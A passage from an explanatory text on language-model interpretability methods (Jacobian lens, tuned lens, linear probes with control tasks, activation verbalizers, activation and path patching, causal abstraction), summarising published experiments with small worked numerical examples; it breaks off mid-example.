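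*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix A had almost no effect, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer. On a prompt where the model had to get from a planet to its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the intermediate word, "Mars", ranked lower or was missing.

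### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that shows such intermediate steps. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a question about small changes. Take the state at layer l and position t, increase one of its d numbers very slightly, and let the later layers run. The final states at position t and at all later positions then shift a little. Dividing each shift by the size of the change gives d numbers for each of those positions, one for each coordinate of the final state. Repeating this for every number in the original state gives a d-by-d table for each pair of positions, called a Jacobian. (In practice, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the tables without running the model again for each change.)

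The lens uses the average of these tables over all positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text resembling what models see in pretraining:

J(l) = average of ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(l, t)

J-lens(x) = softmax( norm( x · J(l) ) · U )

One fixed matrix therefore replaces all the layers after l. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the shifts one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

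Averaging over many unrelated texts mostly removes the effects that are specific to one context. For example, a little more "spider" in a state might mostly raise the score of "eight" if the prompt asks about legs, or "web" if it asks about homes. The effect that remains is the one many contexts share, which is that the model becomes more likely to produce the word "spider" now or later.

In the two-word example, let (p, q) be the state just before the neuron. Where the neuron is active, B's final score is q + 4(p − q), or 4p − 3q. Where it is inactive, the score is q. If it is active in half of all contexts, the averaged Jacobian gives B the score 2p − q. For the state (1.5, 1.25) this is 1.75, compared with 1.25 from the logit lens and 2.25 from the model. A scores 1.5 in all three cases, so the J-lens and the model rank B first, while the logit lens ranks A first. But in any one context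 the model computes either 4p − 3q or q, never 2p − q. The J-lens describes an average over contexts, which may be far from what the model does on a given prompt.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to get from the description to "spider" and then to "eight". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

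Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the researchers checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six sets, the logit lens came close on two of them, and the tuned lens did worst overall. When the task was instead to match the model's next-word probabilities, the tuned lens did best at most depths and the J-lens did worst. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the model will output or what it computes on the way. The comparison between lenses is fair, but the success rates overstate how well all three work, because the researchers picked concepts that are single tokens, knew what to look for, and counted a concept as found if it ranked high enough at any layer.

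The J-lens is limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction for each token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) can only appear as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether an average over so many later layers is too crude to find what is there. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some lists.

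The J-lens is built from measured effects on the output, but these are averages from other texts, so its results for a particular state don't establish causes. When "spider" tops the list for a state, we can predict that the model's answer depends on "spider" there, but only an edit to that state can test the prediction.

### Linear probes

A lens answers in the model's vocabulary. For a property such as "this sentence is false" or "this review is positive", researchers usually train a probe. They collect texts with known labels, run the model on them, and save the state at a chosen layer and position for each text. A linear probe then assigns a weight to each of the state's d numbers. For a yes-or-no label, it computes

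s = w · x + k

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset k so that the correct labels get high probabilities. Researchers then keep both fixed and measure how often the probe is right on examples it was not trained on. Each recording has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring moments of one recording produce nearly identical states.

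The model with three coordinates (a, b, c) shows what a perfect score leaves open. Positive inputs give the state (1, 1, 0), negative inputs give (−1, −1, 0), and the output is 2a + 4c. Each of the following readouts calls an input positive when its value is above zero:

| Readout | Positive input | Negative input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| b | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| a + b | 2 | −2 | 100% |
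| a − 50c | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 2a + 4c (the model's own formula) | 2 | −2 | 100% |

The model doesn't use b, but a probe on b alone does just as well, and more test examples would not change that. A probe trained in the usual way, with all weights starting at zero, would read a + b, because every training example changes the weights by some multiple of (1, 1, 0). This gives a and b equal weights and c none. A sparse autoencoder would find the same mixture.

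Even a probe with a perfect score does not show what information the model uses. It may not show that the model worked anything out either, since a probe can score well through shortcuts. Researchers use different controls against different shortcuts.

### Random labels

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can tell from a state which word it belongs to, it can memorise a tag for each word and do well without any sign that the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on in probes for ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probes on these labels. Random tags contain no grammar, so a probe can get them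 right only by memorising. The accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The thousand hidden units raised the real score by a tenth of a point and the memorising score by more than 21 points. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer's accuracy may be slightly higher because the word itself is easier to identify from its states.

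Other researchers accept the need for a control but object to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control always gives it the same tag, so the control rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags falls substantially when the states come from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the states as well as the probe, so low selectivity isn't always due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. This number rises with the complexity of the probe or the number of examples it needs, so memorising the labels increases it.

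A control with random labels can rule out a shortcut only if a probe trained on those labels can still use it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure from states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling the labels across all positions would have removed the link between position and success, so the real probes could have beaten that control by using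 position alone.

### Simple baselines and new tasks

A probe may also pick up information that was already easy to read from the input. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the input itself, or on the states of a model with random weights, and see how much more accurate the probe is on the trained model's states.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for π0.5, a model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. Their probes predict how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On recordings of one task from outside the training distribution, a linear probe on the states reached an R² of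 0.807. A linear probe on the raw observations reached about −2,628, with an average error of 12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The paper concludes that the model's representation makes the robot's progress decodable. This seems right for linear readouts, since the model must have turned the pixels into something easier to use. But the pixel baseline fails so badly that it is easy to beat. The images must contain the information, because the model has no other way to see how far the robot has got, so a small image classifier would have been a harder test.

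Testing a probe on new topics, formats or tasks shows whether it depends on details of its training examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on some of ten simulated tasks, such as placing fruit on a plate or putting a flower in a vase, and tested them on the rest. They state in their summary that a single linear probe generalises to unseen tasks, but their detailed results are more mixed. With one training task, the best task gave an R² of 0.39 on the others, and with eight, the best combination gave about 0.85. The average over all combinations was about 0.05 with one task and 0.37 with three, and then levelled off. At every number of training tasks, some combinations did worse than always guessing the mean. A researcher who trains a probe on a few tasks therefore cannot know in advance whether it will work on a new one.

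### Changing one factor

A probe can pass all these tests and still track the wrong property if that property is correlated with the right one in all the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on new examples from the same source as the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right values when someone changes an input factor that the property depends on.

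Progress depends on the task: if a robot is halfway through putting a pear on a plate and the instruction changes to putting an apple there, it has made no progress on the new task. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore swapped the noun in the instruction, left the images unchanged, and ran the model again. Their first probe, on the earliest layer of the language part of the model, had an R² of 0.95 on ordinary examples, but its predictions hardly changed with the swapped noun. It had learned to estimate progress from the images without using the instruction, which always matched the images in the ordinary data.

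The choice of layer probably contributed. At the earliest layer, attention has done little or nothing to combine the instruction with the images, and the probe used the average over all positions. Changing one word therefore shifts that average by about the same small amount whatever the images show.

They then trained a new probe at layer 10 and included examples with swapped instructions, all labeled 1 (no progress). The new probe stayed near 1 when the noun was wrong and followed progress when the noun was right, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. They attribute the drop to the rough labels and the lower scores possible at that layer, and consider the improvement worth the lower R².

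This is doubtful evidence of strong decodability. The paper's definition requires the probe to handle the change without having trained on it, but this probe was trained on the same kind of swap. It may have learned to detect that the named object is not the one being moved, which would be enough to produce a 1.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the robot was given a swapped instruction and still went for the original object in all ten episodes. A linear probe can detect the swap in the layer 10 states, but the swap did not change the robot's choice of object. Even a readout that responds correctly to a controlled change in the input does not show that the model's behaviour depends on what it reads out.

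### Readouts in sentences

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict, and a lens gives only a list of words. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to describe states in sentences. In Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the researcher writes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" for the describing model, or decoder. The researcher then inserts a state from the model under study, the target, into the decoder's run and lets the decoder continue the text. This needs no training if the decoder is a copy of the target. Pan and colleagues instead train the decoder on LatentQA, a dataset that pairs states with questions and answers about them, and give it the states from all positions of a layer at once.

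A decoder can correctly answer "What is the currency of this country?" in three ways, and the answer looks the same in each case. The target model may have computed the currency and stored it in its states. The states may contain only the name of the country, and the decoder may supply the currency from its own knowledge. Or the decoder may guess.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) first tested a baseline that uses no states, giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six kinds of factual questions, the baseline and the trained decoder were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline was right 68% of the time, the trained decoder 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct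 the input text from the target's states at layer 15. An ordinary Llama that received this reconstruction in place of the original text answered about as well, on average, as the trained decoder. So on these questions, a decoder could score this well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, fine-tuned the target on their biographies, and confirmed that it had learned the facts. Both kinds of decoder still scored 0% on all six attributes.

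They then reversed the arrangement, so that the decoder learned facts about invented people and the target did not. A decoder that only reported what was in the target's states should have scored zero, but the trained decoder was right in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, and Patchscopes makes one attempt for each layer of the decoder and counts as right if any attempt contains the answer. Either way, the answers cannot have come from the target, which had no information about these people.

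These tests used question-answering and models with 8 billion parameters, and decoders have developed since. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents decoders trained on a larger and more varied set of questions, with states from several layers. In some of its tests, the target model has been changed by further training, and the decoder has to report something that is in the states but not in the prompt, without having received states from such a model before. This is closer to what Li and colleagues ask for, because the decoder cannot find the answer in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists made-up answers, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify that answers are faithful to the state as problems. It also warns that a decoder can look better than it is by reconstructing the surrounding text. Its partial remedies include better training conversations and using states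 from several layers and positions at once.

Gurnee and colleagues also mention a design in which a network must be able to rebuild the state from its description. This ties the text to the state more closely than answering questions does, though they warn that the output of any method that produces free text can contain invented details. For now, a decoder's sentence is best treated as a hypothesis that a probe or an edit can test.

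### What success and failure allow one to conclude

A readout that has passed the relevant controls shows that the information is present in the state, in a form that the readout can extract, on the kind of input tested. The first robot probe shows this only for visible progress on tasks with matching instructions.

The form in which a state holds information matters because its mere presence shows little. Hewitt and Liang note that if a state preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. That probe's success would show only that the model has not yet discarded the input. A linear probe supports a more interesting claim. Neurons and attention heads also begin by taking dot products with the state, so a single neuron could in principle pick up in one step what a linear probe can extract, though the probe doesn't show that any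 neuron does.

A failed readout shows less than a successful one, because the information may be present but require a different readout, as it did in three cases. On a test prompt for GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions from the same states. In the robot model, the probes trained with swapped instructions had an R² below zero at the five earliest layers, but the simpler probe had reached 0.95 at the first of them. With the Othello model, a linear readout worked only when the probes used different labels.

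The information may also be elsewhere in the model. Li and colleagues took their states from the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. The fine-tuned target model could have stored its facts about the invented people in its weights and added them to the stream only in later layers, or only when a prompt required them. The decoders' score of 0% is consistent with this, but it is also consistent with the facts being present in those states and the decoders failing to extract them.

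To prove that a state carries no information about a property, researchers need two inputs that differ in the property but produce exactly the same state. For example, the three-coordinate model gives every positive review the state (1, 1, 0), whether the review is long or short, so no readout can recover the length. States in large models are almost never identical, so researchers have to settle for weaker evidence. They can test whether the same method, with the same amount of data, finds a comparable property at the same layer and position. If it does, they can at least rule out that the method missed the original property because it cannot detect any property there.

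## What does activation patching show?

A probe can read coordinate b of the three-coordinate model perfectly, even though the model doesn't use b. Activation patching can distinguish b from a, which the model does use, because it edits the state and then runs the rest of the model from there.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the source, and saves its states, then runs it on the other prompt, the target. During the target run, the researcher overwrites the state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one, leaves the other states at that layer unchanged, and lets the later layers run as usual. The researcher then compares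 the output with those of the two unedited runs, for instance by the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can find. States from "The Louvre is in" help locate where the model handles the landmark, while states from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt help locate where it handles the language. Patching cannot find components that do the same thing in both runs. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, it misses the components that make the model answer with a country.

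*Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, a post on a personal blog, applies the procedure to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The source prompt is a question about which of Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton and Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the target prompt is the same question about Taylor Swift. "Albert Einstein" and "Taylor Swift" are both two tokens long, so the positions in the two prompts match. The score for "Isaac" is 20.06 in the Einstein run and 16.38 in the Swift run, where the model outputs "Michael". Patching every state separately takes 2,240 runs, one for each of the 28 tokens at each of the 80 layers.

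### The size of an effect

To compare patches, researchers usually express the result as a fraction of the difference between the two unedited runs:

effect = (patched output − target output) / (source output − target output)

The output has to be a single number, here the score for "Isaac". The denominator is 20.06 − 16.38, or about 3.69, so a patch that raised the score to 18.22 would have an effect of 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and an effect of 1 means it moved the output to the source run's value. Effects can fall outside this range, and in the Llama experiment they ranged from −0.25 to 1.11.

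The output of the three-coordinate model is 2a + 4c. In this example, the target is a positive input with state (1, 1, 0) and output 2, and the source is a negative input with state (−1, −1, 0) and output −2.

| Copied from the source | Patched state | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| a only | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| b only | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| c only | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

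Patching separates a from b, which no probe on these states could do. But c also gets an effect of 0 despite its large weight, because it is 0 in both runs. The whole-state patch succeeds but doesn't show which part of the state mattered. A successful patch shows that, for these prompts, the difference between these two natural states changes this output. Like a readout, it doesn't show which layer produced the difference.

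The size of the effect also depends on which output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one. Layers add to the scores, so a component's contribution to this difference depends little on what other components have already contributed. By contrast, adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score, and so look like a partial success. Looking at the two scores separately reveals this.

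### Mapping layers and positions

In the Llama experiment, patching had large effects at the token "Einstein" in the early layers, and at "Newton" and the comma after it in the middle layers. From layer 34 on, the largest effects were at the last token of the prompt. This suggests that information about the profession moves from the names to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The handoff is the first layer at which later positions already hold the information, so editing the original position no longer affects the answer.

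Some results in such a map are certain in advance. Positions before the first changed token have identical states in both runs, so patching them does nothing. Replacing the embeddings of all the changed tokens turns the target prompt into the source prompt, which gives an effect of exactly 1. Replacing the last position's state after the final layer also gives exactly 1, because the scores depend only on that state. The experiment is informative about the states between those embeddings and that final state.

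In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) mapped what happens when a comment or a name in a computer program contradicts the code. They wrote three versions of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the words and the code agree, as in a function that tests whether a number is even. In the second, one word changes, such as "even" to "odd", and in the third, the code changes instead. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict each function's output. Contradictions lowered accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and for some models up to 49% of answers matched the misleading words. They had kept only functions on which a contradiction misled at least one model, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary code.

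They then patched states between the agreeing and contradicting versions, in both directions. Their measure was the effect defined above, with the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers as the output. They excluded pairs in which the two unedited runs differed by less than 0.1, because dividing by a tiny number makes a trivial change look large. For each kind of position, they recorded the largest effect at any layer:

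| Position | Median of the largest effects | Layer where it typically occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word or code | 1.01 | about 2 |
| Selected tokens in between | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.00 | 23–26 |

The models have 28 or 32 layers. The values near 1 were almost guaranteed, because a patch at those positions close to the input or the output must have nearly the full effect. The middle row is more informative. It shows that about a third of the way through the network, a few tokens that are the same in both versions, such as the 0 in the test for even numbers, already hold much of the difference. Each comparison had 3.7 such tokens on average, with a median of one. But a token counted only if its effect was at least 0.3, so the median effect of 0.52 describes tokens selected for having large effects.

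In a second task, the models wrote tests for the same functions. Tokens in the half-written test also held part of the difference, with the largest effects around layers 11 to 13. The conflict therefore affected the states at tokens the models had generated, as well as at those in the prompt.

### Restoring and damaging

Often one of the two runs (the intact run) shows the behaviour of interest and the other (the damaged run) doesn't. Denoising puts an intact state into the damaged run to test whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a damaged state into the intact run to test whether the intact state was necessary for the behaviour.

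Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose that two components, A and B, each have the value 1 in the intact run and 0 in the damaged run. The table shows what happens to the output when a researcher patches A alone:

| How the output depends on A and B | Intact A in the damaged run | Damaged A in the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(A, B) | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
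| Both are needed: min(A, B) | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Each contributes half: (A + B)/2 | rises from 0 to 0.5 | falls from 1 to 0.5 |

When A and B are redundant, damaging either one changes nothing, so a researcher who runs only this test might conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one brings back the whole output. When both are needed, damaging either one removes the whole output, and restoring only one has no effect. The two tests agree only when the contributions of A and B are additive. Real models can be harder to test than the case in the first row, because some components take over a task only after others have been damaged.

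Current tools still use this distinction. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The library uses a preferred and a less preferred answer as the two runs, can patch activations from either run into the other, and divides the effect by the original difference between the two scores.

Restoring a state can also restore the effects of components that the researcher did not patch. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects the intact head and both words. Damaging the components one at a time shows that the neuron, the head and both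 embeddings are needed.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used restoration to look for where a model recalls facts. They gave 1,000 prompts to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One example was "The Space Needle is in downtown", to be completed with "Seattle". For the damaged run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". Then they restored one state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

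The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, because the model computes its prediction from them. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions of particular layers at the subject's last token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered at most 1.6.

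In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the feed-forward layers at that position to their outputs from the damaged run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention layers fixed did not produce this pattern. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing with 501 facts on another model, GPT-J, and found a similar pattern, except that attention had a strong effect in the earliest layers.

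In the tests, restoring these states recovers much of the lost probability. For the early states, this recovery depends on the feed-forward layers that follow at the same position. The tests are weaker evidence about where the model stores the facts. The noise destroyed the subject's name, so some of the feed-forward layers may have been combining "Space" and "Needle" into one landmark rather than retrieving its city. The result also depends on the amount of noise, since a little less can leave the model able to answer.

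### Heads and paths

A patch can also replace only what one attention head adds to the stream. Even this can hide opposing effects, as the worked example with the words A and B shows. There the head's output reaches the final scores directly and also activates the neuron, which favours B. Path patching changes the head's output along only one of these routes. To keep the arithmetic short, replace it with zero:

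| Where the head's output is replaced | Final state | B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (1.5, 2.25) | 0.75 |
| On the direct route to the scores | (0, 2) | 2 |
| On the route through the neuron | (1.5, 1.25) | −0.25 |
| On both routes | (0, 1) | 1 |

The head lowers B's lead by 1.25 directly and raises it by 1 through the neuron. An ordinary patch of the head changes both routes at once, so it shows only the net effect of 0.25.

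Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. The patched-in activations came from prompts with the same sentence patterns but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Wang and colleagues tracked which attention heads directly influenced which others, and counted a path as direct even if it passed through feed-forward layers.

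They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct route from each head to the scores identified three heads, in layers 9 and 10, that attend to a name and copy it to the output. It also identified two heads that lower the right answer's score. The queries of the three copying heads determine where those heads attend. Patching the routes into these queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit, meaning the set of components that together perform the task, has 26 heads.

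To test the 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names, leaving the feed-forward layers alone. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's average score difference. A simpler circuit that left out some of the heads came even closer to the full model, so this result alone isn't strong support for the circuit. Removing the three copying heads from the model lowered the score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. In the hardest test, the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two differed by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original score difference of 3.56. The 26 heads can do most of the task, but the model has other ways of doing it.

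Wang and colleagues also suspected that the heads in the circuit that detect the repetition pass on where the repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it was. When they patched in outputs from sentences in which this position was different, the score difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the heads further along the chain. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

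Wang and colleagues also reasoned that, if the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", where Mary is the right answer, raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning the other name a third time instead gave 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the hypothesis predicted its result.

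### Patching along a direction

Since the axes of the stream are largely arbitrary, the part of a state that matters may not correspond to any coordinate. A researcher can instead copy only the amount of a direction v and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

new state = target state + ( (source state − target state) · v ) v

In the rotated version of the three-coordinate model, the positive state is (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), the negative state is (−4/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the output is 2q + 4r. Copying the coordinates p, q and r one at a time from the negative state to the positive one has effects of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so no single coordinate moves the output all the way. The old coordinate a now lies along v = (2, −1, 2)/3. The two states differ by −2 along this direction, so the patched state is

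(4/3, 1/3, 1/3) − 2 · (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) = (0, 1, −1)

Its output is 2 − 4 = −2, an effect of 1. The same method works with several directions at once, which together span a subspace. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a general form, in which the researcher converts states into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back.

A probe may supply the wrong direction to patch. If trained on this model, it would weight a and b equally. The two natural states differ only along that mixture, so patching it copies the whole difference and again has an effect of 1, although the model uses only half of the mixture. A patch can even succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines this illusion on the task with Mary and John.

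### Predicting the result of each swap

Many edits can change a model's output, including edits that break something, so a patch is much stronger evidence when a hypothesis predicts the exact output in advance. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and call such a patch an interchange intervention.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a particular state, and then adds z. For the target input (1, 2, 3), the network normally outputs 6. Suppose that state is replaced with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the target and output 12, which isn't the correct sum for either input.

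A single match is not enough to confirm the hypothesis, because other hypotheses can predict the same number:

| What the state contributes to the output | Predicted output, source (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 9) separates the first two hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number can be anything from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. When all these predictions hold, along with the corresponding ones for the state that holds z, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that an intervention on a step of the procedure has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*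 (2021) explains that having a causal structure means satisfying many statements about what would happen under interventions. Showing only that a patch changes the output tests very few of these statements.

Real networks rarely match a hypothesis perfectly. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older transformer in which each position can attend to the whole text, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT was right on 88% of test examples. The researchers hypothesised that it first works out the relation between matching parts of the two sentences, such as "every baker" and "no angry baker", and then combines the results. For each part and each candidate location, they swapped states between all pairs of 1,000 examples. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer.

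For almost every part, the researchers found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in an LSTM network that had only 46% accuracy. Probes could predict the relation between two of the phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps worked in only a few. This is good evidence that information is available in many places where this hypothesis about its use fails. The group sizes are weaker evidence, because the researchers selected each group for its successes and required only one swap within it to have a predicted answer different from the original. Later work often reports a simpler figure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

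Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that much larger models closely match such a prediction. They built 15 sets of prompts. Each prompt contains a context and a request, such as a story followed by a question about its city. The source prompt might ask for the city in one story, and the target prompt for the main character's name in another story, set in Paris. They replaced only the target's state at the last position with the source's, so the later layers still had access to the target's story at the earlier positions. If the last position holds the request but not yet the answer, the model should answer "Paris", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

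In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 left the target's answer unchanged. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source's question about the target's story, as accurately as it normally answers such questions. Patches after layer 27 made it give the source's own answer. Damage alone would not produce the result at layers 15 and 16, because the patched model has to find a particular word in a story that the source prompt did not contain.

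Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that each model could do with more than 70% accuracy. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, after a patch at the best layer, the model gave the predicted answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives to correct answers. The main exception was a simple pattern-matching task in the large models. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state must hold more than the wording or position of the question.

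They also checked whether the patched model worked in its usual way. They wrote ordinary prompts for Pythia-2.8b that combined the source's question with the target's story, and compared each component's behavior on these prompts with its behavior after a patch. The attention patterns and direct effects on the scores differed by less than 12%. This is unusually good evidence that a patch triggered the model's normal processing, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

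The same patch can replace an unwanted request. Variengien and Winsor added misleading text to stories, which reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy at naming the city to 15.5%. Patching in the last position's state from a prompt without the misleading text raised accuracy to 97.5%. The question was always about the city, so one trusted prompt could supply the right request for every story.

Patching whole states showed a clear division between when the model holds the request and when it holds the answer, but the attention heads that turn one into the other varied from story to story. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

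## When does a patch mislead?

Patches on single directions or components give more detail than patches on whole states, but they are easier to misread. A patch along one direction can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Removing a highly active component can also have almost no effect.

### A direction that works by accident

In the three-coordinate model, with output 2a + 4c, patching b or c alone from the negative input (−1, −1, 0) into the positive one (1, 1, 0) has no effect, since the formula ignores b and c is 0 in both states. Now patch only along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two. The states differ by (−2, −2, 0), and the amount of v in that difference is −√2, so the patched state is

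(1, 1, 0) − √2 · (0, 1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0, −1)

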